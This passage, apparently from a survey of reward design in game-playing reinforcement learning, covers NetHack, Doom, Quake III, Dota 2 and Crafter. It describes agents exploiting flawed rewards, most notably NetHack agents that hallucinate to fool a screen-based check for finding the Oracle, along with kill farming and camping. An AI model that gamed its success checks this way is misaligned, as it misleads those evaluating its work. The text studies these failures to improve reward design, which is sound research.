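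The Oracle reward had the opposite problem. It was closest to a real milestone in the game, but only one agent, a lucky Valkyrie, found the Oracle, so the agents learned almost nothing from the reward. Küttler and colleagues also tried random network distillation, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations. It raised the monks' success at finding the stairs from 77% to 91%, but none of the agents trained with it found the Oracle. An agent in NetHack meets unfamiliar situations almost everywhere, so the bonus does little to steer it toward the Oracle.

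*MiniHack the Planet* (2021) presents a toolkit for building small custom tasks from NetHack's monsters, items and rules. Researchers can use it to study one skill on its own, which is difficult in the full game. Farming is easier to rule out in these tasks because the designer controls what reappears, but an agent that masters them may still be unable to combine the skills to win the full game.

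### Measuring progress against human games

*BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, replaces NetHack's score with an estimate of progress. According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, its designers used records of human games to calculate how often players who reached each dungeon level or experience level went on to win. The starting level counts as 0% progress and ascension (winning) as 100%, and an agent receives the higher of its dungeon-level and experience-level percentages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, gives the ranges as 1 to 50 for dungeon level and 1 to 30 for experience level.

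For example, suppose that 10% of the people who reach dungeon level 10 go on to win, and 4% of those who reach experience level 8 do (both figures are invented). An agent that reaches both would get 10%. If it then killed a hundred more newts without gaining another experience level, it would get nothing more. The measure depends only on the highest levels reached, so an agent can't keep earning reward from easy kills.

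An agent can still raise its progress by camping on the first floor and gaining experience levels, because the measure counts only the higher of the two percentages. Counting the lower one instead would force the agent both to descend and to gain levels, but would penalise players who deliberately put off levelling.

Applying human statistics to agents is also a problem. People who reach level 10 have usually gathered equipment and learned to fight on the way, which is part of why some of them win. An agent that runs straight down the stairs gets the same percentage, even if it is about to die. This matters less while BALROG uses the percentage only to evaluate models, but an agent trained on it might learn to dive as deep as it could.

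In BALROG's original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview made the most progress of any model. It was an early reasoning model, so its result is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Motif: a reward from the game's messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge what counts as good play. NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." on about 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers trained agents on the score, collected messages from their games, and showed the messages in pairs to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each pair, Llama 2 chose the message that suggested better play, or neither.

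They then trained a small network to give each message a number r that fits these choices. If two messages have the values r₁ and r₂, the network predicts that Llama 2 will prefer the first with probability

eʳ¹ / (eʳ¹ + eʳ²).

A message whose value is 2 higher than another's should win 88% of the time. Researchers use the same technique to learn rewards from human comparisons.

During training, the agent receives this number as a reward whenever the message appears, with two changes. Values below a threshold become zero, which removes some of the noise in Llama 2's judgements. The program also divides the reward by Nᵝ, where N is how many times the message has appeared in the current game and β sets how fast repeated messages lose value.

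Dividing by the count greatly reduces the reward from farming. An agent that kills 100 newts and sees the same message each time would earn 100 times the first reward without the division, about 5.2 times with β = 1, and only about 1.6 times with β = 2. But an agent can still earn more by producing different messages, for example by killing different kinds of monster.

Agents trained on Motif's reward alone reached higher scores than agents trained on the score itself. The score-trained agents rushed downwards for the points they got on each new level, and met monsters they weren't ready to fight. Agents trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards did best. They used their fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, although they didn't live as long as those trained on Motif's reward alone.

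This supports the case for some levelling before descending. An agent rewarded only for score would eventually have scored higher if it had prepared, but it didn't learn to. With its training method, it apparently learned more easily from the immediate reward for the next staircase than from the delayed benefit of becoming stronger.

Klissarov and colleagues also changed the agent's behaviour by changing the instructions to Llama 2. Telling it to prefer agents that go down the dungeon increased descents by 17%, while telling it to prefer combat increased kills by 150%. In the combat version, the most preferred messages included "You miss the newt." An agent can produce that message with a failed attack, so the reward encouraged fighting more than winning fights. Dividing the reward by the count would at least limit how much the agent could earn by repeatedly missing a newt.

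### The hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov and colleagues then combined Motif's reward with a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle. The agents succeeded in about 30% of games (Dharna and colleagues report 40%), on a task where no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched the games, they found that the agents almost never left the first level.

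The agents learned to complete the task by hallucinating. An agent would survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kill it and eat the corpse. While a character in NetHack hallucinates, other monsters appear on the screen as random creatures from anywhere in the game. The agent then found another monster and stayed beside it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and was still hallucinating, the monster would sometimes look like the Oracle. NLE then detected what looked like the Oracle next to the agent and marked the task complete.

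The agent camped on the first level, but it wasn't farming, because it received the Oracle reward only once per game. Adding up the reward around a loop would therefore not have revealed the problem. The flaw was that the program detected success by checking what was on the screen instead of which creature was really there.

Klissarov and colleagues tested a fix that counts a success only when the agent isn't hallucinating. They report that Motif still performed well, though it succeeded less often. The combined reward could therefore teach an agent to look for the real Oracle once the false one no longer counted.

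### Why a stronger explorer found it

The loophole was presumably open to every earlier agent trained on the task, but using it requires a long chain of unlikely events. Suppose an untrained agent has a 1% chance of completing each of four steps after completing the one before: surviving until it meets a yellow mold, killing it, eating the corpse, and waiting peacefully beside a monster that turns into the Oracle. It would complete the chain once in 100 million games. If better skills raise each chance to 20%, it would succeed about 1,600 times in a million games, often enough to learn from.

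Motif's reward taught most of these skills by encouraging the agent to fight and stay alive. It didn't teach the last step, which was to hold back when the agent would normally attack the monster. But once a few agents had done this by chance and received the 50 points, training could reinforce it. The real Oracle was much harder to reach, because the agent had to find its way down at least four levels and fight stronger monsters on each. Better exploration made the agent more likely to find either route, and the one using the drug was easier to find.

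Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when combined. That describes what they observed, but the Oracle reward may have been flawed on its own. An agent trained only on that reward behaved acceptably because it never found the Oracle or hallucinated finding it. Until the researchers excluded hallucinating agents, a hallucinated Oracle earned the same reward as the real one, so any agent that explored well enough might have discovered the exploit, with or without Motif. Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers should never assume an environment is free of such exploits just because earlier agents didn't find any. Later experiments test more directly whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more often.

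Even with Motif, the agent didn't always learn the exploit. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama 2 while keeping nearly the same meaning, the new reward led the agent down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The two versions showed no significant difference when trained on the game's score, so a researcher who compared them only by score could not have predicted that one of them would learn to eat the mold.

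## Doom, Quake III and Dota 2: kill rewards in games with a winner

In a competitive game, killing opponents is part of the intended play, and camping may be a good way to win. A team that waits at the enemy's spawn point and kills players as they return can keep them out of the match altogether. But time spent farming kills can also benefit the other side, a risk that an agent killing newts near NetHack's entrance doesn't face.

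A designer can tell useful camping from farming by testing whether camping helps the agent win. Suppose an agent in a team shooter camps at the enemy spawn point, averages 30 kills a match and wins 60% of its matches (all the figures in this example are invented). The designer then keeps the agent away from the spawn point and plays it against the same opponents, and its average drops to 18 kills. Camping was helping it win if its win rate also falls, say to 50%, but it was farming if its win rate rises to 70%. With 1,000 matches in each condition, a gap in win rate of more than about five percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The designer can also retrain the agent on the match result alone and see whether it still camps.

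Watching a few matches is a poor substitute for this test, because good play can look like a mistake. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind on a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was so unconventional that players thought the operator might have misplaced the stone, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

The test doesn't measure whether camping is fair. If spawn camping wins matches but the designer dislikes it, the problem is in the game, and protecting players for a few seconds after they respawn would address it directly. Penalising camping would only make the agent worse at winning.

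### Doom deathmatches, where kills are the score

In a deathmatch in the first-person shooter Doom, every player fights alone, dead players respawn, and the score is measured in frags (kills minus suicides). Researchers have trained agents to play deathmatches since at least 2016, and *Gunner* (2025) presents a recent agent.

The player with the most kills wins a Doom deathmatch, so an agent that wins by camping has done what the game asks. The deathmatch task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016) gives +1 for each kill and nothing at the end of the episode. Its map has a hall where enemies appear and four rooms to the sides. An agent that stands in the hall and shoots enemies as they arrive is doing the task, even though it is spawn farming.

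Camping in a deathmatch is a fault only if the agent would get more frags by moving around. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) describes a worse fault, in which the first agents fired constantly to hit any enemy who walked into the line of fire. Lample and Chaplot tried penalising the use of ammunition, but the agents kept firing when the penalty was small and never fired when it was large. They concluded that the agents couldn't reliably see enemies, so no penalty could teach them when to shoot. They trained the network to detect enemies as well as choose actions, which greatly improved its play in every scenario they tried.

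They also shaped the reward. The agent gained reward for kills and for picking up health, weapons and ammunition, and lost reward for suicides, losing health and shooting. They do not report the size of each reward or penalty.

When Lample and Chaplot trained a single network on the whole task, the agent tended to stay in one area and wait for enemies. They don't explain why, but their rewards may have encouraged it. An agent that explores is likely to lose health to enemies it hasn't seen, while one that waits can still kill opponents that wander past.

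To fix this, they split the agent into two networks. One fights whenever an enemy is in view, and the other moves around the map when there is no enemy or no ammunition. The navigation network trained on a map without enemies. It gained reward for picking up items, gained a small reward for the distance travelled since the last step, and lost reward for walking on lava. Training it separately kept the reward for travelling from competing with the reward for kills, so the agent had no reason to run away from a fight to cover more ground.

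The distance reward fails the loop test, since an agent could collect it indefinitely by running laps around a room. But Lample and Chaplot report only that it made the agent explore faster and stopped it turning in circles.

The table shows the agents' results against the game's built-in bots, with frags calculated from the agents' kills and suicides. Each agent played for 15 minutes on each map. The known map was small, and its only weapon was a rocket launcher. On the other maps, agents started with a pistol and could find better weapons.

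| Maps and agent | Kills | Suicides | Frags | Deaths | Kills per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known map, no navigation | 167 | 15 | 152 | 36 | 4.64 |
| Known map, with navigation | 138 | 10 | 128 | 25 | 5.52 |
| Training maps, no navigation | 43.0 | 1.7 | 41.3 | 15.2 | 2.83 |
| Training maps, with navigation | 66.8 | 3.1 | 63.7 | 14.6 | 4.58 |
| New maps, no navigation | 32.0 | 0.3 | 31.7 | 10.0 | 3.12 |
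| New maps, with navigation | 43.0 | 1.3 | 41.7 | 6.0 | 6.94 |

Moving around clearly helps on the larger maps, where the agent needs to find better weapons. On the small map, the agent without navigation got 24 more frags. That difference could be chance in a 15-minute test, but there is no sign that moving around helped the agent win there. Lample and Chaplot plausibly explain that the agent didn't have to look for bots because the map was small and full of them.

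Lample and Chaplot used kills per death as their main measure, and navigation improved it in every case. Because an agent can raise this ratio by camping to avoid deaths, they also reported the number of kills. The ratio is misleading on the small map, where it makes the agent with fewer kills look better. Their agent, Arnold, also had the best ratio in the 2016 Visual Doom AI Competition but came second in both tracks.

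### A penalty for standing still

The agent F1 won on the competition's known map, with 559 frags to Arnold's 413. Wu and Tian (2017) trained F1 and published the sizes of its rewards in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Kill | +1 |
| Death | −1 |
| Each action, just for being alive | −0.008 |
| Each action with little movement | −0.03 |
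| Each unit of distance moved | +0.00009 |
| Each unit of health lost | −0.05 |
| Each unit of health picked up | +0.04 |
| Each unit of ammunition used | −0.04 |
| Each unit of ammunition picked up | +0.15 |

An agent that stands still loses 0.038 per action, so the reward for a kill offsets only 26 actions, or roughly two and a half seconds. Even F1, which averaged a kill about every 12 seconds in the competition, would have lost several times more by standing still between kills than it gained from each one. Camping could therefore almost never earn a net reward. Running in circles shouldn't either, because an agent would have to move 89 units in a single action for the distance reward to offset the penalty for being alive. That is about six times the minimum distance an agent had to move on the competition map to avoid being counted as staying put by Wu and Tian.

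These rewards largely determine in advance whether the agent will hold a corner, which the designer might have preferred to leave to training. Even if holding a corner were the best tactic on some map, the agent would be unlikely to learn it.

One of Wu and Tian's agents camped anyway. They first trained on a simple square map with a few pillars, then on the more complicated competition map. The version trained only on the square map didn't move very often, and on the competition map it stayed in one place and ambushed opponents who passed by. Its training also penalized standing still, so it probably camped because it had never learned its way around a map like this one, rather than because camping earned more reward.

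In Wu and Tian's own tournament, the camping agent averaged 3.56 frags per game on the competition map, compared with 0.48 for the game's built-in bots. A version of the agent that had trained on this map and kept moving averaged 8.58. The agent could have learned to score much higher than it did by camping, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of camping, because the moving agent also had more training and knew the map.

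The table also subtracts 0.04 for each unit of ammunition used and adds 0.15 for each unit picked up. An agent that fires at a wall and then collects a replacement therefore gains 0.11 each time, as long as ammunition reappears on the map. This loop fails the check described earlier, but the agents didn't exploit it. Wu and Tian report that their agents seldom picked up ammunition, even when they had run out. This hurt them less than it might have because players respawn with a fresh supply.

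Health is different because the penalty for losing a unit is slightly larger than the reward for picking one up, so the agent can't profit by getting hurt and healing. But the penalty for losing 100 units is 5, and with the penalty for death, an agent that dies from full health loses as much reward as it gains from six kills. If it risked its whole health bar in each fight and took no damage when it won, it should refuse any fight with more than a one in seven chance of death. F1 evidently didn't avoid fights to that degree. Other players were shooting at it anyway, and killing them was one way to stop losing health.

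*Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a simpler reward for the same kind of match,

reward = (change in health) / 100 + (1 for a kill).

Losing all 100 units of health here cancels the reward for exactly one kill, and healing restores exactly the reward that damage took away. According to the paper, this balance is meant to keep the agent from preserving its health at the expense of killing opponents.

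### Evolving the reward weights in Quake III

Both Doom teams chose their rewards by hand. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues instead adjusted the rewards automatically during training, according to which agents won (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018).

The Quake III Arena experiments used Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooter. To score, a player has to enter the opposing base, pick up the flag there and carry it home, where their own flag must be in place. Players can tag opponents, this version's equivalent of a kill. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and respawns at their own base after a delay. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

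The agents learned nothing when they were rewarded only for winning. They chose 15 actions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a result only 30 seconds away was discounted to about 1% of its value. The game awards its own points much more often.

| Event | Default points |
|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 |
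| Agent tags any other opponent | 1 |
| Agent picks up the opposing flag | 1 |
| Agent returns its own team's flag | 1 |
| Seven other events, such as being tagged or conceding a capture | 0 |

An agent trained on these points could earn as much by tagging six respawning opponents as by capturing a flag. It would lose nothing when opponents tagged it or captured its team's flag, so it could collect a high reward while losing the match.

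Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once and gave each its own weights for the 13 events. The starting weights had random sizes, but the researchers chose the signs so that capturing a flag was always rewarded and conceding a capture was always penalised. Each agent then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its own weighted reward. From time to time, the training program compared an agent with another from the group, using ratings based on their match results. If the agent was weak enough, it copied the stronger one's network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied reward weight or training setting then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, so that the group kept trying new weights.

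An agent whose weights make tagging too valuable might camp beside the enemy spawn point and neglect the flags. It may collect more of its own reward than any other agent, but if it loses matches, the program will replace both the agent and its weights. Larger weights won't prevent this, because the program compares only wins, so Jaderberg and colleagues in effect built the match-result test into training.

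Early on, agents put a large reward weight on picking up the opposing flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. If tagging had been distracting agents from the flags, the process could have reduced its reward instead. Tagging more valuable opponents, or being better at tagging, presumably helped the agents win.

The researchers compared two versions of the agent that differed only in their rewards, one using the default points and the other using evolved weights. In a version of the game where a pair of agents fetches flags without opponents, the agents with default points scored 14 flags per match and those with evolved weights scored 23. The agents had trained on the full game, so this tests how well they had learned to move around and cooperate. It doesn't directly measure how much the evolved weights improved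 their chances of winning against opponents.

The complete agent also had a network with two parts running at different speeds, which helped it act consistently over longer periods. It scored 37 flags in the same test and won more often than strong human players in the full game. Agents that used the default points and trained only against copies of themselves levelled off below strong humans.

This method takes a lot of training. Each of the 30 agents played about 450,000 games, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play. It also needs a result that the program can read automatically and that the designer wants agents to achieve. In a game without an opponent, such as Kangaroo, someone would first have to decide what counts as winning.

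### Waiting in the opponent's base

Jaderberg and colleagues looked for recurring behaviour by dividing games into two-second segments and having a program sort them into 32 groups. One group consisted of waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. The researchers call this "opponent base camping" and describe it as a well-known human tactic.

Waiting at the opponents' base saves time because the flag returns there after a teammate captures it, and an agent already in place can pick it up at once instead of crossing the map. The agents were waiting for a flag rather than for players, so this isn't spawn camping in the usual sense. But on the indoor maps, a team's flag and its players' spawn points are in the same room. An agent waiting for the flag would be well placed to tag opponents as they respawned, which would also increase its reward for tags. A designer who saw only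 those tags might easily mistake the tactic for farming.

Training offers some evidence that this camping was a good strategy. It appeared early, in a group of agents that survived by winning. By comparison, the agents also learned to follow a teammate carrying the flag, but mostly stopped later in training. Among the agents tested, only those with the two-speed network camped in the opposing base, and they were also the strongest. This doesn't prove that camping caused the wins, since the two-speed network may have helped in other ways. Forcing the complete agent to leave the base and measuring its win rate would test this, but Jaderberg and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

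The scripted bots used as opponents in the evaluation have a setting named "CAMPER". It is 0 for the weakest bots, 0.5 for the second strongest level and 0 again for the strongest. People who program opponents for this game evidently treat camping as an ordinary behavior, and it isn't a simple sign of skill or weakness.

How well a tactic works also depends on the opponent. Two professional games testers played against a pair of the trained agents on one fixed, complex map. After six hours of practice, they could win consistently by learning which routes the agents preferred and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. A behaviour that helps agents win matches against other agents can therefore still fail against people who have had time to study it.

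### The reward table for Dota 2

Dota 2 is a strategy game between two teams of five players. Each player controls a hero, and a team wins by destroying a large building called the ancient in the opposing base. Weaker units called creeps constantly march from each base towards the other. Players kill them for gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which strengthens the hero. A match lasts about 45 minutes.

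*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the world champions in two straight games. OpenAI wanted the agents to win but trained them with a much more detailed reward. Team members who knew the game wrote this reward at the start of the project and changed it little afterwards.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
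|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | whole team |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | one hero |
| Landing the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | one hero |
| Killing a creep of one's own side to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | one hero |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | one hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | one hero |
| Each unit of gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 | one hero |
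| Change in health, from empty to full | 2 | one hero |
| Change in mana (energy for spells), from empty to full | 0.75 | one hero |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | whole team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | whole team |
| Change in the ancient's health, from empty to full | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying a tower, depending on its position | 2.25 to 4.5 | whole team |
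| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | whole team |
| Unlocking mega creeps, a stronger type | 4 | whole team |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | one hero |

The most surprising entry is the −0.6 for killing an enemy hero. Berner and colleagues explain that a kill already earns a very high reward in gold and experience, so the penalty reduces the total but still leaves agents with a gain. They give the same reason for the −0.16 on creeps, which lowers the total for a final blow to about 0.4.

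Without this correction, the reward would overcount kills. Much of a kill's value comes from the gold and experience it gives, which make the hero stronger. If the designer already rewards gold and experience, a separate bonus for the kill rewards that value twice.

### Following one kill through the table

Suppose a hero kills an enemy and gains 300 gold and 400 experience (both amounts are invented). The gold adds 1.8 to the hero's reward and the experience adds 0.8. The kill itself subtracts 0.6, so the total is 2.0. The victim loses 1 for dying. This example ignores the health that both heroes lost in the fight.

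The training program then shares part of the reward within each team. The share depends on a number τ, which Berner and colleagues call team spirit. If a hero has earned ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

At τ = 0, each hero receives only its own reward. At τ = 1, all five heroes on a team receive the team's average reward, which is 0.4 for the killer's team and −0.2 for the victim's.

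Finally, the program subtracts the opposing team's average from every hero's reward. The victim's team averages −0.2 and the killer's team averages 0.4, so each hero on the killer's side gains another 0.2 and each hero on the victim's side loses 0.4.

| Team spirit τ | Killer | Each of the killer's teammates | Victim | Each of the victim's teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
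| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The rewards in each row add up to zero across the ten heroes. If OpenAI had given +1 for a kill instead of −0.6, each hero on the killer's team would receive 0.92 at τ = 1, about 50% more.

Team spirit also changes how kills compare with other goals. Every hero on the team receives the full reward for a tower, which is at least 2.25. At τ = 0, the killer receives 2.2 for a kill, nearly as much as for the cheapest tower, but at τ = 1 that tower is worth almost four kills to each hero. Heroes at τ = 0 also have a reason to compete with their teammates for the final blow, since whoever lands it receives eleven times as much as each teammate.

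Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1 because the team wins or loses together, but agents learned faster early in training with lower values. When heroes share all their rewards, each is rewarded for many things its teammates did, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions were useful. In the researchers' tests, τ = 0 worked best at the very start, and τ = 0.5 did better once the agents had become moderately skilled.

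### Kill rewards in Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a similar game, in which heroes collect gold and experience and try to destroy the enemy's base. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), which introduces software for training agents on it, sorts the rewards it provides into five groups:

- gold, experience and a penalty for not acting
- kills, deaths, assists and final blows
- health, and damage to the enemy hero
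- attacks on the enemy's turrets and crystal
- the result of the match

The paper labels the first group "farming related", using "farming" as players of these games do, to mean gathering gold and experience from creeps. Players consider this a normal part of good play.

A single kill can earn reward from the first three groups at once, because the agent damages the enemy hero, gets credit for the kill and collects the gold and experience. The double counting that OpenAI corrected in Dota 2 can arise here too. To find the total reward for a kill, a designer has to add up everything the agent receives when an enemy dies, not just the weight on kills. Users of the software can replace the supplied rewards with their own, and may need to repeat this sum whenever they change any of the three groups.

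*Hokoff* (2024), a collection of recorded games and tests based on Honor of Kings, also makes its reward zero-sum. It combines several kinds of reward into a weighted average for each hero and then subtracts the enemy's reward. Anything the enemy gains from killing the agent's hero therefore counts against the agent, even if the designer forgot to penalise death.

### What subtracting the enemy's reward prevents

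If two teams in Dota 2 could earn reward without fighting, both might learn to avoid each other and kill creeps on opposite sides of the map. Under OpenAI's rule, each team's gains cancel the other's, so this would earn them nothing overall. A team benefits only by collecting more reward than its opponent or by making it harder for the opponent to collect.

The rule also deals with the exploit in which StarCraft II agents let enemy shields grow back. OpenAI's agents receive reward for their own heroes' health, so the subtraction turns any damage to an enemy hero into a gain for them. Cutting an enemy hero from full health to half lowers that hero's reward by 0.56 and raises the reward of each hero on the other team by about 0.11. If the enemy recovers completely, those heroes each lose the 0.11 they gained.

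The health reward isn't proportional to health. At a fraction x of full health, the program values a hero's health at

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

of the full amount. Half health is worth 72% of full health, so the second half of a hero's health is worth more than twice as much as the first. This gives agents a reason to finish off wounded enemies and to protect their own wounded heroes.

A team can still farm kills when the enemy's reward is subtracted from its own. If it controls a spawn point and kills each enemy who appears there, it gains reward every time and its opponents lose an equal amount. Those losses put pressure on the opponents to change how they play. OpenAI's agents trained against current and past versions of themselves, so the losing side also learned and could find a way out. The scripted enemies in StarCraft II can't adapt like this, which makes them easier to farm.

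### Shrinking rewards over the match

Heroes in Dota 2 become much more powerful as a match goes on. A hero that struggles to kill one creep early on can later kill several with a single blow. Berner and colleagues found that without a correction, training concentrated on the end of the match because most of the reward was there. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

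0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the match began. Rewards shrink to 60% after ten minutes, 36% after twenty and about 22% after thirty.

This makes kills worth less compared with winning as the match goes on. With full team spirit, the kill in the example gives each hero 0.6 at the start of the match, while winning gives 5, so a win is worth about eight kills. After 30 minutes, the same kill gives 0.13, and a win is worth 39 kills.

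This rule can help prevent farming, although Berner and colleagues didn't introduce it for that purpose. If a team earned the same amount from creeps every minute forever, the rule would limit its total reward to 20 minutes' worth of earnings at full value. Unlike in the opening example, the farm's value would stay limited as the discount factor approached 1. The limit disappears if the team's earnings grow by about two-thirds or more every ten minutes, which offsets the shrinking. Heroes become much stronger over a match, so the rule may not cap the farm's value in practice.

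Shrinking the rewards as a match goes on gives agents a weaker signal about what to do late in the match, apart from winning. That seems acceptable in Dota 2, where winning is close by then. It would work less well in a game whose most important fights come after the rewards have shrunk but long before the end.

### Five heroes in one lane

OpenAI's Dota 2 agents developed something like team camping. Three lanes connect the two bases, and good teams usually spread out to collect gold and experience from all of them. At one stage, all five heroes preferred to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who came. Berner and colleagues say this gave more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources in the other lanes.

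They responded by randomly assigning each hero to certain lanes and penalising it for leaving them. At the start of a match, a hero lost 9 in reward for a minute in the wrong lane, compared with the 2.0 it earned for the kill in the example.

Agents later trained without lane assignments did about as well, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. With more training, the agents might have learned to spread out anyway, since doing so would eventually earn them more reward. Here too, they may have stayed put because they had explored too little, rather than because the reward was flawed. The penalty did little harm, perhaps because the random assignments still exposed the agents to many different arrangements.

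### Training on the result alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they rewarded the agent only for the match result. They expected little from it. To make a distant result count, they lengthened the agent's planning horizon from three minutes to an hour by using a discount factor of 0.99996. With a three-minute horizon, a win ten minutes away would have kept less than 4% of its value.

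The agents learned much more slowly than with the detailed reward, but still became good enough to beat a scripted opponent consistently. They reached about 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0, the scripted opponent a little over 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. From watching the games, the researchers thought these agents played the early part of the match less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

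Fighting therefore passes the match-result test in Dota 2, because agents learned to do it with no reward for kills, damage or gold. Collecting gold and experience from creeps early on is also good play, but these agents apparently didn't learn to do it well, because the benefit comes so long before the result that training had trouble connecting the two. So a behaviour that disappears under a win-only reward isn't necessarily farming, since the agent may have failed to discover that it helps. Blocking the behaviour in an agent that already knows it gives a clearer answer, because that comparison doesn't depend on what a new agent learns.

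Even OpenAI's detailed reward did not reflect some improvements in play. While investigating a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the changed agent beat the original in about 55% of games. Both versions earned roughly the same reward, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training never produced the improvement.

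## Crafter, Minecraft and Pokémon Red: rewards that pay once or up to a limit

Unlike Dota 2, survival and adventure games often have no opposing team to punish an agent for farming. Designers of several such games therefore reward the agent only the first time, or the first few times, it does something.

### Crafter: a reward for the first zombie

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers food, water and materials, builds tools and fends off monsters in a newly generated world each episode. The game keeps replacing the zombies that live on the grassland and adds more at night, so an agent could farm them if it earned a reward for every kill.

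Hafner instead defined 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and defeating a zombie. The agent receives

- +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode
- −0.1 for each health point it loses
- +0.1 for each health point it regains.

An episode lasts until the player's health reaches zero or 10,000 steps have passed. Suppose an agent could kill a zombie every 100 steps (a made-up rate). If every kill gave a reward of 1, the agent could earn 100 from zombies in a full episode, compared with 21 from all the other achievements together. Under Hafner's rule, it would earn only 1 from zombies, however many it killed.

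An agent can earn the health reward repeatedly but can't farm it, because losing health points and regaining them adds up to zero. The player has at most 9 health points, so the health reward can lower an episode's total by at most 0.9. Rounding the total up to a whole number therefore gives the number of achievements.

Some agents learned to fight from a single reward per episode. Hafner trained PPO, Rainbow and DreamerV2 agents for a million steps each. DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. The table shows the share of training episodes in which each agent unlocked each of four achievements, alongside results for random play and human experts.

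| Player | Collects wood | Defeats a zombie | Defeats a skeleton | Makes a stone pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 24.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PPO | 83.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Rainbow | 74.9% | 39.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| DreamerV2 | 92.7% | 53.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Human experts | 100.0% | 84.0% | 31.0% | 78.0% |

After the agent defeats its first zombie, fighting another can reduce the agent's health but can't earn it an achievement. Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps to see what more training would do. It learned to hide from zombies in caves at night, and even dug its own caves and blocked the entrances with stones. The reward should encourage this behavior, but Hafner didn't train an agent that was rewarded for every zombie, so we can't tell how much of the hiding was due to the limit. Hiding also protects the agent while it sleeps, and waking up safely is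 one of the achievements.

The limit didn't stop the agent from repeating useful actions. Eating a home-grown plant gives a reward only once, but DreamerV2 sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit as a steady source of food. A hungry player eventually loses health and dies, so the agent had a reason to keep eating even without a reward for each meal. Similarly, an agent still has a reason to kill a second zombie that is about to hurt it.

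### The cost of paying only once

Crafter's rule makes learning harder when an agent has to repeat an action before it can progress. The agent needs several pieces of wood to build a table and tools, but only the first piece gives a reward. It has to learn that the others are useful from the rewards for what it builds with them. That may be one reason DreamerV2 collected wood in most episodes but almost never made a stone pickaxe, though the longer sequence of steps would be difficult under any reward.

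Hafner also noticed that an agent with limited capacity may do best to master the easy achievements and ignore the hard ones. The reward gives no reason to prefer a hard achievement, since a diamond earns the same +1 as a sapling. Hafner left the reward alone but measured performance differently, with the score

S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1,

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% increases the sum by 0.69. Raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95% increases it by only 0.05, although it adds five times as much to the agent's average reward. On this score, DreamerV2 reached 10.0% and the human experts 50.5%.

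*Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) tests language-model agents on Crafter, lists all 22 achievements in their instructions, and scores each episode by the fraction they unlock. It also varies how often zombies appear, from none to twice the usual rate. Killing zombies unlocks only one achievement, so once an agent has killed one, extra zombies mostly add danger. If every kill earned points, doubling the number of zombies would give agents more to farm. Removing all zombies should make the zombie achievement impossible, so a perfect agent could unlock only 21 of the 22.

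### Once or every time in the MineRL diamond task

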